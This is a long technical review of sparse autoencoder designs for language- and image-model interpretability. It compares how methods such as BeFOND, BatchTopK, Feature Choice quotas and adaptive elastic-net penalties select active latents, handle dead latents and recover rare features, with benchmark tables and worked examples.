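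Preconditioning also can't add examples of a rare feature. Dividing by a small $\rho$ gives each example more weight, but it also amplifies any noise in that example, so a feature that appears only ten times in the training data remains hard to learn.

### How BeFOND chooses active latents

BeFOND chooses which latents are active without an encoder or a budget $k$. For each input, it gives every latent a low initial probability of being active, then revises the probabilities over several rounds. A latent's probability rises if its direction matches the input, and falls if other latents already account for the same part of the input. A latent counts as active if its final probability is above one half.

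These repeated rounds reduce interference between overlapping features, but they also slow training. BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. Because BeFOND differs from a BatchTopK SAE both in how it chooses active latents and in how it learns, its results are harder to attribute to preconditioning.

### A benchmark with known features

SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, generates activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. For each sample, it first draws which features are present, with some weak correlations between them. It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. In this hierarchy, a feature can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never appear together. Finally, it draws a strength for each remaining feature and adds up their directions. Samples contain 34 features on average.

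Feature frequencies follow a Zipf curve with $\alpha = 0.5$, stretched to run from 40% down to 0.05%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features. But an SAE of that size has to leave out or merge most of the 16,384 features, whatever their frequency, so the BeFOND paper used a full-width version of the test, with as many latents as features.

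Each method was trained on about 200 million samples, so even the rarest features appeared about 100,000 times. The test shows how well a method learns features that appear in a small share of the data but still have many examples. It does not cover features with only a handful of examples.

The first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each latent with one true feature so that the directions match as closely as possible overall, then averages the similarity of the pairs. Random directions would score no more than about 0.15. The second is the F1 score for how well each latent detects its matched feature. The last two F1 columns below show the average over all features and over the rarest quarter.

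| Method | MCC | F1, all features | F1, rarest quarter | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.898 | 0.970 | 0.952 | 0.3 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.813 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 2 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.726 | 570 |
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.524 | 149 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.583 | 0.546 | 0.405 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.536 | 0.445 | 0.298 | 1,672 |
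| JumpReLU | 0.483 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 8,092 |

BeFOND detected rare features almost as well as common ones, while BatchTopK did much worse on the rarest quarter of features than on features overall. JumpReLU did worse still, although its latents do not compete for a shared budget. About half of JumpReLU's latents were dead. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

### Selection or learning speed?

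The matching-pursuit result is hard to explain by slow learning alone. Matching pursuit picks latents one at a time, and even without Fisher preconditioning it detected the rarest quarter of features slightly better than the average feature. So an ordinary optimiser could learn these rare features from 200 million samples if the SAE chose active latents well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit learned the true features poorly with 4,096 latents, but at full width every feature can have its own latent.

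The paper also tested modified versions of three baselines, still using Adam and with one training run each. The changes raised BatchTopK's F1 on the rarest quarter from 0.299 to 0.585, JumpReLU's from 0.190 to 0.729 and Matryoshka's from about 0.4 to 0.846.

For BatchTopK, the main change was a rule called MinFire, which keeps each latent's highest positive score in the batch before filling the rest of the batch's budget. With 1,024 samples per batch and an average budget of 45 per sample, there are 46,080 places, and MinFire can reserve up to 36% of them. This makes rarely selected latents much more likely to be selected.

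MinFire also gives almost every latent a gradient in every batch, whereas the rarest features appear in only about 40% of batches. It may therefore help by speeding up learning as well as by easing competition. The modified version also had a budget of 45 instead of the original 35 and lowered the learning rate towards the end of training, so these changes may explain some of the improvement.

A separate comparison gives more direct evidence that the learning rule matters. With natural gradients for both inference and learning, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.280 on the rarest quarter after 1,000 updates. Two versions that learned with ordinary gradients scored lower than that even after 100,000 updates. One of them kept BeFOND's natural-gradient inference, so the learning rule was the main difference. But each version had its own tuned settings, including the strength of the sparsity term. The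 comparison may also exaggerate the benefit over Adam, since the mean-field baseline, which also revises its activations over several rounds but learns with Adam, reached 0.726.

On activations from Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND gained more from a wider dictionary than BatchTopK did. This would be expected if rare features are learned more slowly and the additional latents have to represent rarer features. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BeFOND's accuracy in one-latent probing rose from 0.771 to 0.789, while BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained about 0.006. At the largest width, BeFOND matched public JumpReLU SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million.

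Part of that last advantage may come from whitening, which raised one-latent probing accuracy in Sarawatula and Klindt's experiments. The public SAEs did not use whitened activations, but the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did, so comparing with those two is fairer. None of these probing results covers rare features separately.

### Bird attributes and first letters

Human annotations can also be used to check whether an SAE has a latent for a rare concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on image models' outputs for bird photographs that people had labelled with 312 attributes, such as belly pattern and leg colour. They matched each attribute to the latent, or small group of latents, that best predicted it. For the image model CLIP, these latents predicted the attributes much less well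 on average than simple classifiers trained directly on the model's outputs, so the latents captured only part of the information about the attributes.

Both explanations predict the worst matches for the rarest attributes, but the scoring would lower their scores anyway. The SAEs had at most 4,096 latents and, in most designs, 32 active latents per image, so the average latent fired on at least 0.8% of images. Suppose an attribute is present in 0.1% of images, and a latent of average frequency fires on every one of them. Seven out of eight of its firings would still be on other images, which limits its F1 to

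$$\frac{2 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 0.8} \approx 0.22$$

A low match could also mean that the image model does not represent the attribute clearly, or that the annotations are unreliable.

First letters allow a direct comparison between rare and common features. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured absorption for the 26 latents or groups of latents that detect a token's first letter in Gemma 2 2B. Their method adds a regulariser, a training loss that discourages an SAE from spreading one concept over several latents with similar directions. The loss depends on activations summed over a batch, so they checked whether it protected rare letters less than common ones.

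Common letters seemed to have slightly higher absorption rates than rare ones, with a rank correlation of +0.40 between a letter's frequency and its absorption rate. The linear correlation was +0.30 and not statistically significant. The rare letters Q, J and X all had rates below 0.1.

Jin and colleagues describe the SAE only as "Batch TopK" and do not state whether they trained it with the regulariser. Their conclusion that the regulariser's pressure "remains effective" for rare letters makes sense only if they did, in which case the result may not hold for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

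Absorption also differs from never learning a feature, and a common letter has more frequent words that could get their own latents. Even a rare first letter covers many words, so results for rare letters are little evidence about a feature that appears on one token in a million.

### Separating the two explanations

The full-width test cannot show whether rare but very strong features crowd out others, because average strengths barely vary in SynthSAEBench's standard settings, while frequencies vary by a factor of 800. SynthSAEBench's generator could support a better test because researchers can set frequency and strength separately. Oozeer and colleagues built artificial data of this kind but did not report which features their SAEs recovered.

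A researcher could make a small group of rare features much stronger while keeping every feature's frequency fixed, then measure how well the SAE recovers the features whose strength did not change. If the lottery is real, BatchTopK should select the latents for these unchanged features less often, and the SAE should recover them less well. If slow learning is the only problem, their recovery should stay about the same. Better recovery of the strengthened features would not distinguish between these explanations, because greater strength helps a latent both get selected and learn.

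The researcher could then repeat the experiment with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, using the same optimiser, data and average number of active latents, so that any differences would come from how they select latents. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test suggests that selection does have an effect, because TopK recovered far more features than BatchTopK when frequencies varied widely. Similarly, the researcher could test the effect of learning speed by adding Fisher preconditioning to the decoder of a BatchTopK SAE without changing its selection rule. Training for longer would also help distinguish the two causes, because a slowly learned feature should eventually catch up, while a latent that repeatedly fails to be selected may never do so.

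## Feature Choice: a quota of activations for each latent

TopK limits how many latents can fire on each token, and BatchTopK limits only the total for the batch. Neither rule guarantees that a given latent will ever fire. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) proposed Feature Choice, which guarantees this by giving every latent a quota, a set number of tokens on which it is active in each batch. Ayonrinde proposed it to prevent dead latents, a year before Oozeer and colleagues described the activation lottery. But a quota would also stop strong latents from taking the places of weak ones.

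### Selection as a matching problem

Ayonrinde treats selection as allocating a limited number of matches between tokens and latents, where a match means the latent is active on the token. A batch of $B$ tokens has $M = kB$ matches to allocate. The paper's three rules differ only in the extra limit they impose.

| Rule | Extra limit | Scores it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Token Choice (TopK) | $k$ matches per token | The $k$ highest on each token |
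| Feature Choice | $m_i$ matches for latent $i$ | The $m_i$ highest for each latent |
| Mutual Choice (BatchTopK) | None | The $M$ highest anywhere |

The names come from mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Routers usually pick the best experts for each token, which overloads some experts and leaves others with too few tokens to learn much. In *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (2022), Zhou, Lei and colleagues reversed this by giving each expert the same number of tokens, chosen as the ones that score highest for it. Their model reached the same prediction quality as a model with a standard router in less than half the training steps. Balanced loads were only part of the reason. Expert choice averaged 84.0 on eleven language tasks, while a method that balanced the load by assigning tokens to experts by their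 number in the vocabulary averaged 81.3.

Per-unit quotas in autoencoders are older still. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) kept the largest few percent of each unit's activations across a batch of images and set the rest to zero. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on the units' activations. With 2,000 units and a quota of 5%, it misclassified 1.20% of the test images, compared with 1.35% for a classifier trained on their earlier autoencoder, which limited the number of active units per image. When the quota was too small, the units no longer divided the images into parts.

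### Does a larger activation matter more?

All three rules keep the largest scores, so they assume that larger activations matter more. Ayonrinde calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and gives an informal argument for it. Decoder directions have length one, so a latent with activation $\varepsilon$ adds a vector of length $\varepsilon$ to the reconstruction. If the other latents leave an error $e$, and the latent's decoder direction is $d$, adding it changes the squared error by

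$$\lVert e - \varepsilon d \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = -2\varepsilon\,(e \cdot d) + \varepsilon^2$$

An activation of size $\varepsilon$ can reduce the squared error by at most $2\varepsilon\lVert e \rVert - \varepsilon^2$, which is small when $\varepsilon$ is small. A large activation can reduce it more, but may not if its direction overlaps with those of other active latents and their contributions cancel. Ayonrinde expects little cancellation when there are far fewer active latents than dimensions.

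Ayonrinde also has doubts about the assumption. A weak activation could be critical in a particular context, for reconstruction or for what the model does next. Latents may also have different natural scales, so a score of 3 could be weak for one and strong for another. JumpReLU partly avoids this problem because each latent has its own threshold. Ayonrinde notes that Gated SAEs do better in the version that builds in a weak form of the assumption, which could mean the assumption is true. He thinks the assumption could also be a shortcut that helps at first but that larger SAEs would do better without.

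Feature Choice relies on the assumption less than BatchTopK does, because it compares each latent's scores only with each other. Multiplying all of one latent's scores by ten would not change which tokens any latent is active on. Under BatchTopK, the same change could push many other latents below the cut-off, which is the kind of displacement Oozeer and colleagues describe.

### One place for each latent

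The four-token example has four places and four latents, so an equal quota gives each latent one token. S1, S2 and M all fire on t3, where each has its highest score, and R fires on t2. R had no place under TopK or BatchTopK. The only scores that Feature Choice discards are M's on the other three tokens, which leaves a squared error of

$$3.0^2 + 2.8^2 + 2.9^2 \approx 25.3$$

compared with 22.5 for BatchTopK. R's place comes at the expense of M, which now fires on one token instead of two. S1 and S2 lose nothing. An equal quota therefore helps a rare, weak latent but harms the steady, moderate kind that Oozeer and colleagues wanted to protect, because a quota is a maximum as well as a minimum.

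In this example, BatchTopK selects the same activations as Feature Choice would with quotas of two for M, one each for S1 and S2, and zero for R. Any BatchTopK selection corresponds to some set of quotas. So when directions are at right angles, quotas fixed in advance can at best match BatchTopK's error on the same scores. If Feature Choice reconstructs activations better in practice, it must be because its latents have learned better directions or because overlap between directions makes the largest scores a poor choice.

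### From equal quotas to Zipf quotas

Ayonrinde first considered equal quotas, reasoning that a latent's firing is most informative if all latents fire equally often. In a typical setting from his experiments, an SAE has 6,144 latents, and about 49 of them (0.8%) are active on the average token. A batch of 1,536 tokens then has about 75,500 activations to distribute, and each latent gets 12.

A quota of 12 activations per latent in each batch suits few features. A feature present on 40% of tokens appears about 614 times in a batch, so the SAE would need about 50 latents to cover it. A feature present on 0.05% of tokens appears less than once per batch on average, so at least 11 of its latent's 12 activations would fall on tokens without the feature.

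Equal quotas did badly in the experiments. Ayonrinde measured loss recovered, which is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from its own activations, and 0% if it does no better than with the activations removed. Equal quotas were more than 10% worse on this measure than quotas that follow a Zipf curve:

$$m_i = \left\lfloor \frac{C}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}} \right\rfloor, \qquad C = \frac{kB}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (j+\beta)^{-\alpha}}$$

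Here $i$ is the latent's rank by firing frequency, with 1 for the most frequent. The constant $C$ makes the quotas add up to the budget before rounding, and the brackets mean rounding down. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde found that $\alpha$ was about 1 and $\beta$ about 6.8. With these values, $C$ is about 11,200 in the setting above.

| Rank of latent | Quota per batch | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,436 | 93% |
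| 10 | 667 | 43% |
| 100 | 104 | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7% |
| 6,144 | 1 | 0.07% |

The last latent's quota is 1.8 before rounding. Rounding down leaves about 4% of the budget unused.

About 85% of latents get fewer places from the Zipf curve than from equal quotas. Dense latents gain the most. The top 66 latents all have quotas above 10% of tokens, and together they use about 17 of the 49 places on the average token. The top seven have quotas above half of all tokens. Ayonrinde's procedure includes a cap on the quota, which could prevent quotas this large if the researcher sets it low enough.

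The quality of the quotas depends on the curve. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the exponent that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose for their artificial benchmark, the first latent would get 178 tokens instead of 1,436, and the last would get 6 instead of 1. Ayonrinde fitted the curve to how often latents fire in existing SAEs, including TopK SAEs released by Gao and colleagues. It matched those closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.982. But their latents had already competed for places by score. If that competition suppresses some latents, quotas based on the curve will preserve its effect on how often latents fire.

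Ayonrinde trains an SAE with Mutual Choice first, then optionally fine-tunes it with Feature Choice. This order raises the same concern, because a steady latent whose activations were often dropped under Mutual Choice would start Feature Choice with a low rank and therefore a small quota.

### Helping latents before they die

During the Mutual Choice phase, Ayonrinde uses an auxiliary loss for "dying" latents, which still fire but too rarely. A latent is dying if it is among the 25% that fire least often and fires less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts for its rank. In the example above, the latent at rank 5,000 should fire on about 0.146% of tokens, so it counts as dying if it fires on less than 0.087%.

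The loss, called aux_zipf, works like AuxK but uses the highest-scoring dying latents instead of dead ones. AuxK skips dying latents because they still fire. Ayonrinde argues that latents which fire too little are also trained too little, so they become less useful and eventually die. He suspects that many latents revived by AuxK remain in this state.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw something similar in their artificial benchmark. At a budget of 15, many latents in BatchTopK SAEs counted as dead, and even more in Matryoshka SAEs, although both had an auxiliary loss to revive them. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution.

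However, a latent can also fire less than the curve predicts because its feature is rare. The aux_zipf loss does not distinguish this case, so it trains the latent to reconstruct whatever error the other latents have left, which may have nothing to do with the latent's feature. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) uses a simpler loss with the same weakness. This loss penalises every latent that fires less often than a minimum frequency set by the researcher.

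### Results on GPT-2

Ayonrinde trained SAEs with between 3,072 and 24,576 latents on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using texts of 64 tokens. Training lasted up to 10,000 batches, or about 15 million tokens. Both Mutual Choice and Feature Choice recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK did with the same number of active latents. Since Feature Choice SAEs begin as Mutual Choice SAEs and then train further, this comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from the quotas.

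Feature Choice had no dead latents at any width. The table gives the share of dead latents for each design. Resampling means restarting dead latents with new weights during training.

| Design | About 6,000 latents | 16 million | 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.0% | over 90% | – |
| Standard with resampling | 5.1% | – | 64.7% |
| TopK | 0.0% | 7.0% | – |
| Feature Choice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

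In the first column, TopK does as well as Feature Choice. The other designs' figures in the last two columns come from other papers, which studied much larger language models. Gao and colleagues reported the 7% for an SAE trained on GPT-4, and Anthropic reported the 64.7% for one trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The "over 90%" also seems to come from Gao and colleagues, who found it in SAEs without countermeasures, not in the standard design. The designs in these columns therefore differ in language model and training recipe as well as in selection rule.

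GPT-2 is also an easy case. Simon and colleagues found almost no dead latents when they used TopK on GPT-2, but on many protein and vision models, most latents died even with the best settings. In the worst of these, AuxK still left at least 75% of latents dead. Testing Feature Choice on such a model would give better evidence of whether quotas solve the problem.

### What a forced activation means

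Feature Choice prevents dead latents by definition, because a latent with a quota of at least one has to fire in every batch. But firing in every batch doesn't show that the latent has learned a feature. If a feature appears on one token in 100,000, about 1.5% of batches of 1,536 tokens contain it. In the other 98.5%, its latent still has to fire on the token with the highest score, which doesn't have the feature.

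An SAE could avoid these false alarms by setting negative scores to zero after selection. A token could then count toward a latent's quota without the latent being active on it. But the quota would no longer guarantee that every latent fires, and it would not help latents whose scores are always negative.

A quota that is right on average will often be wrong for a particular batch. If every 64-token text starts with the same beginning-of-text marker, a batch of 1,536 shuffled tokens contains 24 markers on average, typically give or take about five. A latent that represents the marker and has a quota of 24 has to fire on other tokens when a batch contains fewer markers, and misses some markers when it contains more. Ayonrinde found about ten latents for the marker, although one should be enough.

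Quotas also require a batch with at least as many activations as the SAE has latents. With 49 active latents per token, a batch of 1,536 tokens has enough activations for fewer than one in 200 of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE. Giving each latent even one activation would require a batch of more than 325,000 tokens, or many more active latents per token. The guarantee is therefore hardest to provide in very wide SAEs, where dead latents are usually most common.

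A latent can also be alive but redundant, which a count of dead latents would not reveal. In his largest runs, Ayonrinde added two losses that penalise similar decoder directions. Without these losses, many of the directions sometimes started to align, which he calls dictionary collapse.

### Using the SAE on a single text

A quota has no clear meaning for a single sentence. If a latent's quota is 11 tokens in 1,536, its share of a 20-token sentence is about 0.14 activations. Zhou and colleagues describe the same difficulty with expert choice when a model processes only a few tokens at a time. Makhzani and Frey removed the quota after training and kept every positive activation, which makes the output much less sparse.

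Ayonrinde suggests applying the quotas to whole batches where possible and using a threshold for single texts. If all latents share one threshold, the quotas lose their effect, because a threshold low enough for R to fire also lets M fire on every token.

A separate threshold for each latent would work better. *MetaSAEs* (2026) uses 5 million tokens to calibrate such thresholds for a BatchTopK SAE, so that each latent fires about as often as it did under BatchTopK. The same procedure could reproduce the average frequencies that quotas impose, and a latent would no longer have to fire on texts that lack its feature. This would remove the dependence on the batch, but not the effect of training a latent on tokens where it was forced to fire.

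### Target frequencies without a batch

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that controls how often latents fire by adjusting their biases. It divides the latents into ten equal groups, with target frequencies from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of each latent that has fired more often than its target. It raises a latent's bias only if the latent has fired on less than one token in a million.

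The target is therefore mainly a maximum, and a latent for a rare feature doesn't have to fire in every batch. If every latent in the 66,000-latent SAEs met its target, about 1,600 would be active on the average token. But these SAEs performed about as well as TopK SAEs with a budget of 300, so most latents probably fired much less often than their targets allowed. The biases are part of the trained SAE, so which latents fire on a sentence doesn't depend on other texts.

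Chen and colleagues tested the method on the feed-forward layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using code and Wikipedia articles. At the same average number of active latents, its reconstruction error was similar to TopK's. In every experiment, the method did better than a version with one target for all latents, which agrees with Ayonrinde's finding that equal quotas do badly.

They also trained SAEs with three random seeds and counted how many latents had a close match in both of the other runs. Their method gave more consistent latents than TopK, but SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. They included only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of latents, ranked by their strongest activation or by how far it stood out from the latent's usual level. This limited the comparison to at most about 200 latents per SAE and left out the weak ones, which a quota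 might help most.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) report that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as that feature occurs. This supports giving latents different firing frequencies, but it also suggests that a latent with the wrong quota may learn a mixture of features.

No published study seems to have tested whether quotas make latents easier to interpret. Ayonrinde planned to use automated interpretability scoring but reported no scores, and Chen and colleagues relied on consistency between seeds. The closest evidence is the BeFOND paper's test on artificial data of MinFire, which is in effect a minimum quota of one activation per latent per batch. MinFire seemed to help a BatchTopK SAE detect rare features.

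## Training losses that spread activation over more latents

Feature Choice sets how often each latent fires. A training loss can influence this frequency indirectly by giving some ways of dividing activation among latents a lower loss than others, as rank stabilization and aux_zipf do. Three other proposals from 2025 and 2026 also change the loss. Their results include fewer dead latents and higher interpretability scores, but none of them measured whether the SAE recovered more rare features.

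### Starvation from overlapping directions

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to decoder directions that overlap strongly. When two latents have almost the same direction, the best sparse code for a vector between them may use only the first latent, and a tiny change in the vector can switch it to the second. An encoder that computes each score with a single weighted sum can't follow such abrupt switches. They argue that training kills these latents by pushing their scores below zero.

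This argument is about SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations. The paper's simpler explanation for TopK is that latents with similar directions compete for the same inputs, and a few dominant ones win repeatedly.

Their alternative, the adaptive elastic-net SAE, has no top-k step. It keeps every positive score and adds two penalties to the reconstruction loss:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i z_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i z_i^2$$

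The first penalty makes the activations sparse, and the second is smaller when similar latents split the activation between them. If a vector needs four units of a direction that two latents have in common, putting all four on one latent adds $16\lambda_2$ to the loss, while putting two on each adds $8\lambda_2$. The activations sum to 4 either way, so the first penalty is the same. The equal split is now the best solution, so a small change in the vector no longer switches the activation from one latent to the other.

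Chaudhry and colleagues prove that when the input moves by a distance $\delta$, the ideal activations move by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

With $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$, the value they used for their largest SAEs, this is about $35\delta$, so the limit is loose. It also applies to the best possible code for fixed directions and weights, not to what a trained encoder computes.

The weights $w_i$ depend on how active each latent has been:

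$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{z}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{z}_i}\right)^{\gamma}, \qquad 0.01 \le w_i \le 10$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the running average of the latent's activation over all tokens, and $\bar{z}_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages for the most active 5% of latents. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a latent has a weight of 2 if its average is a quarter of $\bar{z}_{\text{ref}}$, and 0.5 if its average is four times $\bar{z}_{\text{ref}}$. A latent that fires as strongly as the reference latents but a hundredth as often has a weight of 10.

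A latent for a rare feature is therefore penalized more for each unit of activation. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents in their results to a heavier penalty on highly active latents, but their formula penalizes those latents less. In their theory, the weights are meant to silence latents that represent only noise, and a latent for a rare feature resembles these because its average activation is also low. If they trained with this formula, the more even use probably comes from the squared penalty or from the lack of a top-k step.

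### The Gini coefficient

Chaudhry and colleagues measure evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For $n$ latents with firing frequencies $f_i$ and average frequency $\bar{f}$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{f}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert f_i - f_j \rvert$$

The Gini coefficient of the latents' firing frequencies is 0 if all latents fire equally often and close to 1 if only a few out of many fire. In the four-token example, M fires on three tokens under TopK, S1 on one, and the other two latents on none. The absolute differences in firing frequency over all ordered pairs of latents add up to 5, and the mean frequency is 0.25, so the coefficient is $5 / (2 \times 16 \times 0.25) = 0.625$.

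| Rule | S1 | S2 | M | R | Gini | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0.625 | 79.9 |
| BatchTopK | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0.375 | 22.5 |
| Feature Choice, equal quotas | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 25.3 |

The coefficient doesn't show which latents gain or how high the frequencies are overall. It would stay the same if M and R exchanged frequencies or if every frequency were halved. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same coefficient to compare responses to different transformations, and cautions that it can be low when all the responses are equally weak.

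### Results on Pythia-70M and Llama

Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using about 205 million tokens from the Pile and three random seeds. The table compares their method with TopK at about 128 active latents per token.

| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firing in the top tenth of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
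| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Variance explained | 0.904 | 0.854 |

They call the first row "activation mass", but they calculate it from firing rates, so it doesn't measure activation strength. In the TopK SAE, about 410 latents fill 110 of the 128 places on the average token, and each fires on an average of 27% of tokens. The other 3,700 or so fire on an average of 0.5%. With the new penalties, these averages are 15% and 1.8%. Dead latents explain little of the concentration, since excluding them lowers TopK's Gini coefficient only to 0.89.

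However, the share of unexplained variance rose by half, from 9.6% to 14.6%. The benefit also depends on the number of active latents per token. At about 32, the share of dead latents fell from 13.9% to 1.3%, but at about 16, it rose from 2.3% to 6.6%.

On layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 131,072 latents and 400 million tokens, both methods left many latents dead.

| Active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
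|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

With about 128 active latents, the new SAE had three times as many live latents as TopK but explained much less of the variance.

Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK baseline without an auxiliary loss because they wanted to compare the methods without extra mechanisms for reviving latents. But most researchers train TopK SAEs with AuxK, which might have removed most of the dead latents while worsening reconstruction much less.

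Chaudhry and colleagues also tested SAEs on 1,024 artificial features whose directions shared a large common component. With 16 active latents, 97.7% of TopK's latents were dead, compared with 40.9% for the elastic net. The common component gives the data a mean about nine times as long as its spread, and the offset started at zero. For such data, Simon and colleagues' formulas predict that about 95% of latents are dead before training under TopK, compared with about 30% in an SAE that keeps every positive score. The large mean may therefore explain much of the difference.

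The true features were known in this test, but Chaudhry and colleagues reported dead latents and variance explained, not how many features each SAE found. All the features were equally common, each present in 1.6% of samples, so the test could not have shown whether rare ones fare better.

### Why even use is different from recovery

A high Gini coefficient can reflect how unevenly features occur in the text. For 6,144 latents, Ayonrinde's Zipf curve has a Gini coefficient of about 0.71, with the most active tenth of latents accounting for 66% of firing. If features followed that curve, an SAE with one perfect latent for each feature would have the same coefficient. It could only reach a lower one by splitting common features over several latents or by firing on tokens where rare features are absent. The result of Chen, Sheen and colleagues also suggests that each latent should fire about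 as often as its feature occurs, rather than all latents firing equally often.

Differences in feature strength also concentrate activation on fewer latents. Suppose two features are each present on 10% of tokens, but one is strong enough that its latent is always selected, while the other's latent is selected on only a third of those tokens. The latents then fire on 10% and 3.3% of tokens. The Gini coefficient would be the same if the second feature were present on only 3.3% of tokens and its latent were never crowded out. TopK's Gini coefficient of 0.903 on Pythia-70M could therefore come from differences in feature frequency, differences in strength, or both.

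Some of the evenness on Pythia-70M may come from duplication. At about 32 active latents, a tenth of the elastic net's latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.63, while the corresponding threshold for TopK was 0.33. We would expect this if the squared penalty spread one feature over several similar latents. On Llama the order reversed, with thresholds of 0.14 for the elastic net and 0.31 for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues treat a higher threshold as better for Pythia-70M and a lower one as better for Llama.

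SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark, can distinguish new features from duplicates. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the true feature closest to each latent, count the different features found, and divide by the number of latents. A score of 1 means no two latents track the same feature. Their results also show that an SAE can use all its latents without recovering the true features well, since the matching-pursuit SAEs that learned those features poorly had no dead latents in any setting.

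One of their experiments does suggest that penalties can have an advantage over selection. When they made each feature's strength vary much more between inputs, the standard SAE, which penalises the sum of activations, learned more accurate directions than any other design. They don't know why. The experiment varied strength within each feature, not between features, so it did not test whether strong features crowd out weak ones.

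### Penalising scores before selection

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) keeps the TopK rule and adds a penalty on the latents' scores before selection. Ordinary TopK training hardly constrains a latent's score on inputs where the latent isn't selected. The paper proposes two penalties and tests each separately. Both apply only to the positive scores $a_i$ of latents that TopK selects at least once in the batch, a set written $A$.

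The first penalty is the sum of the scores that miss the cut:

$$R_1 = \sum_{i \in A,\; i \text{ not selected}} a_i$$

In the "Canada" example, TopK selects "country" and "North America", and the penalty on the unselected "noun" and "starts with C" is $2 + 1 = 3$. Training then pushes both of their scores towards zero, although the features are present. This would widen the gap between the selected latents and an unselected latent whose feature is weak but present. If a low score comes from interference instead, pushing it down makes the latent more selective.

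The second penalty includes the selected latents:

$$R_2 = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in A} a_i^2}}$$

Its square is roughly the effective number of active latents. Four equal scores give $2^2 = 4$, while the scores 5, 4, 2 and 1 give about 3.1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing, so the penalty does not shrink the activations as a whole. Its derivative shows which scores it favours. Lowering the penalty means raising every score above

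$$\frac{\sum a_i^2}{\sum a_i} = \frac{46}{12} \approx 3.8$$

and lowering every score below that. "Country" and "North America" would grow, and the other two would shrink. Within a single input, this is the opposite of spreading activation out.

Jacquier and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on the outputs of three image models: CLIP, SigLIP2 and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. They used two photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, and budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The baseline was an ordinary TopK SAE with AuxK. Their main measure, the monosemanticity score, is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on strong activations. The table shows averages over three seeds at $k = 64$.

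| Image model and data | TopK | With $R_1$ | With $R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| CLIP, Open Images | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.401 |
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| SigLIP2, Open Images | 0.519 | 0.545 | 0.522 |
| ViT, ImageNet | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |
| ViT, Open Images | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.195 |

Reconstruction was about as good as the baseline's or slightly better. The first penalty raised the score in all 18 combinations of model, data and budget. Similarity here is measured with the image model under study, so Jacquier and colleagues also used human labels. For each latent, they measured the share of activating images that belonged to the most common class. For the ViT at $k = 32$, this share rose from 0.244 to 0.384 with the first penalty and to 0.310 with the second.

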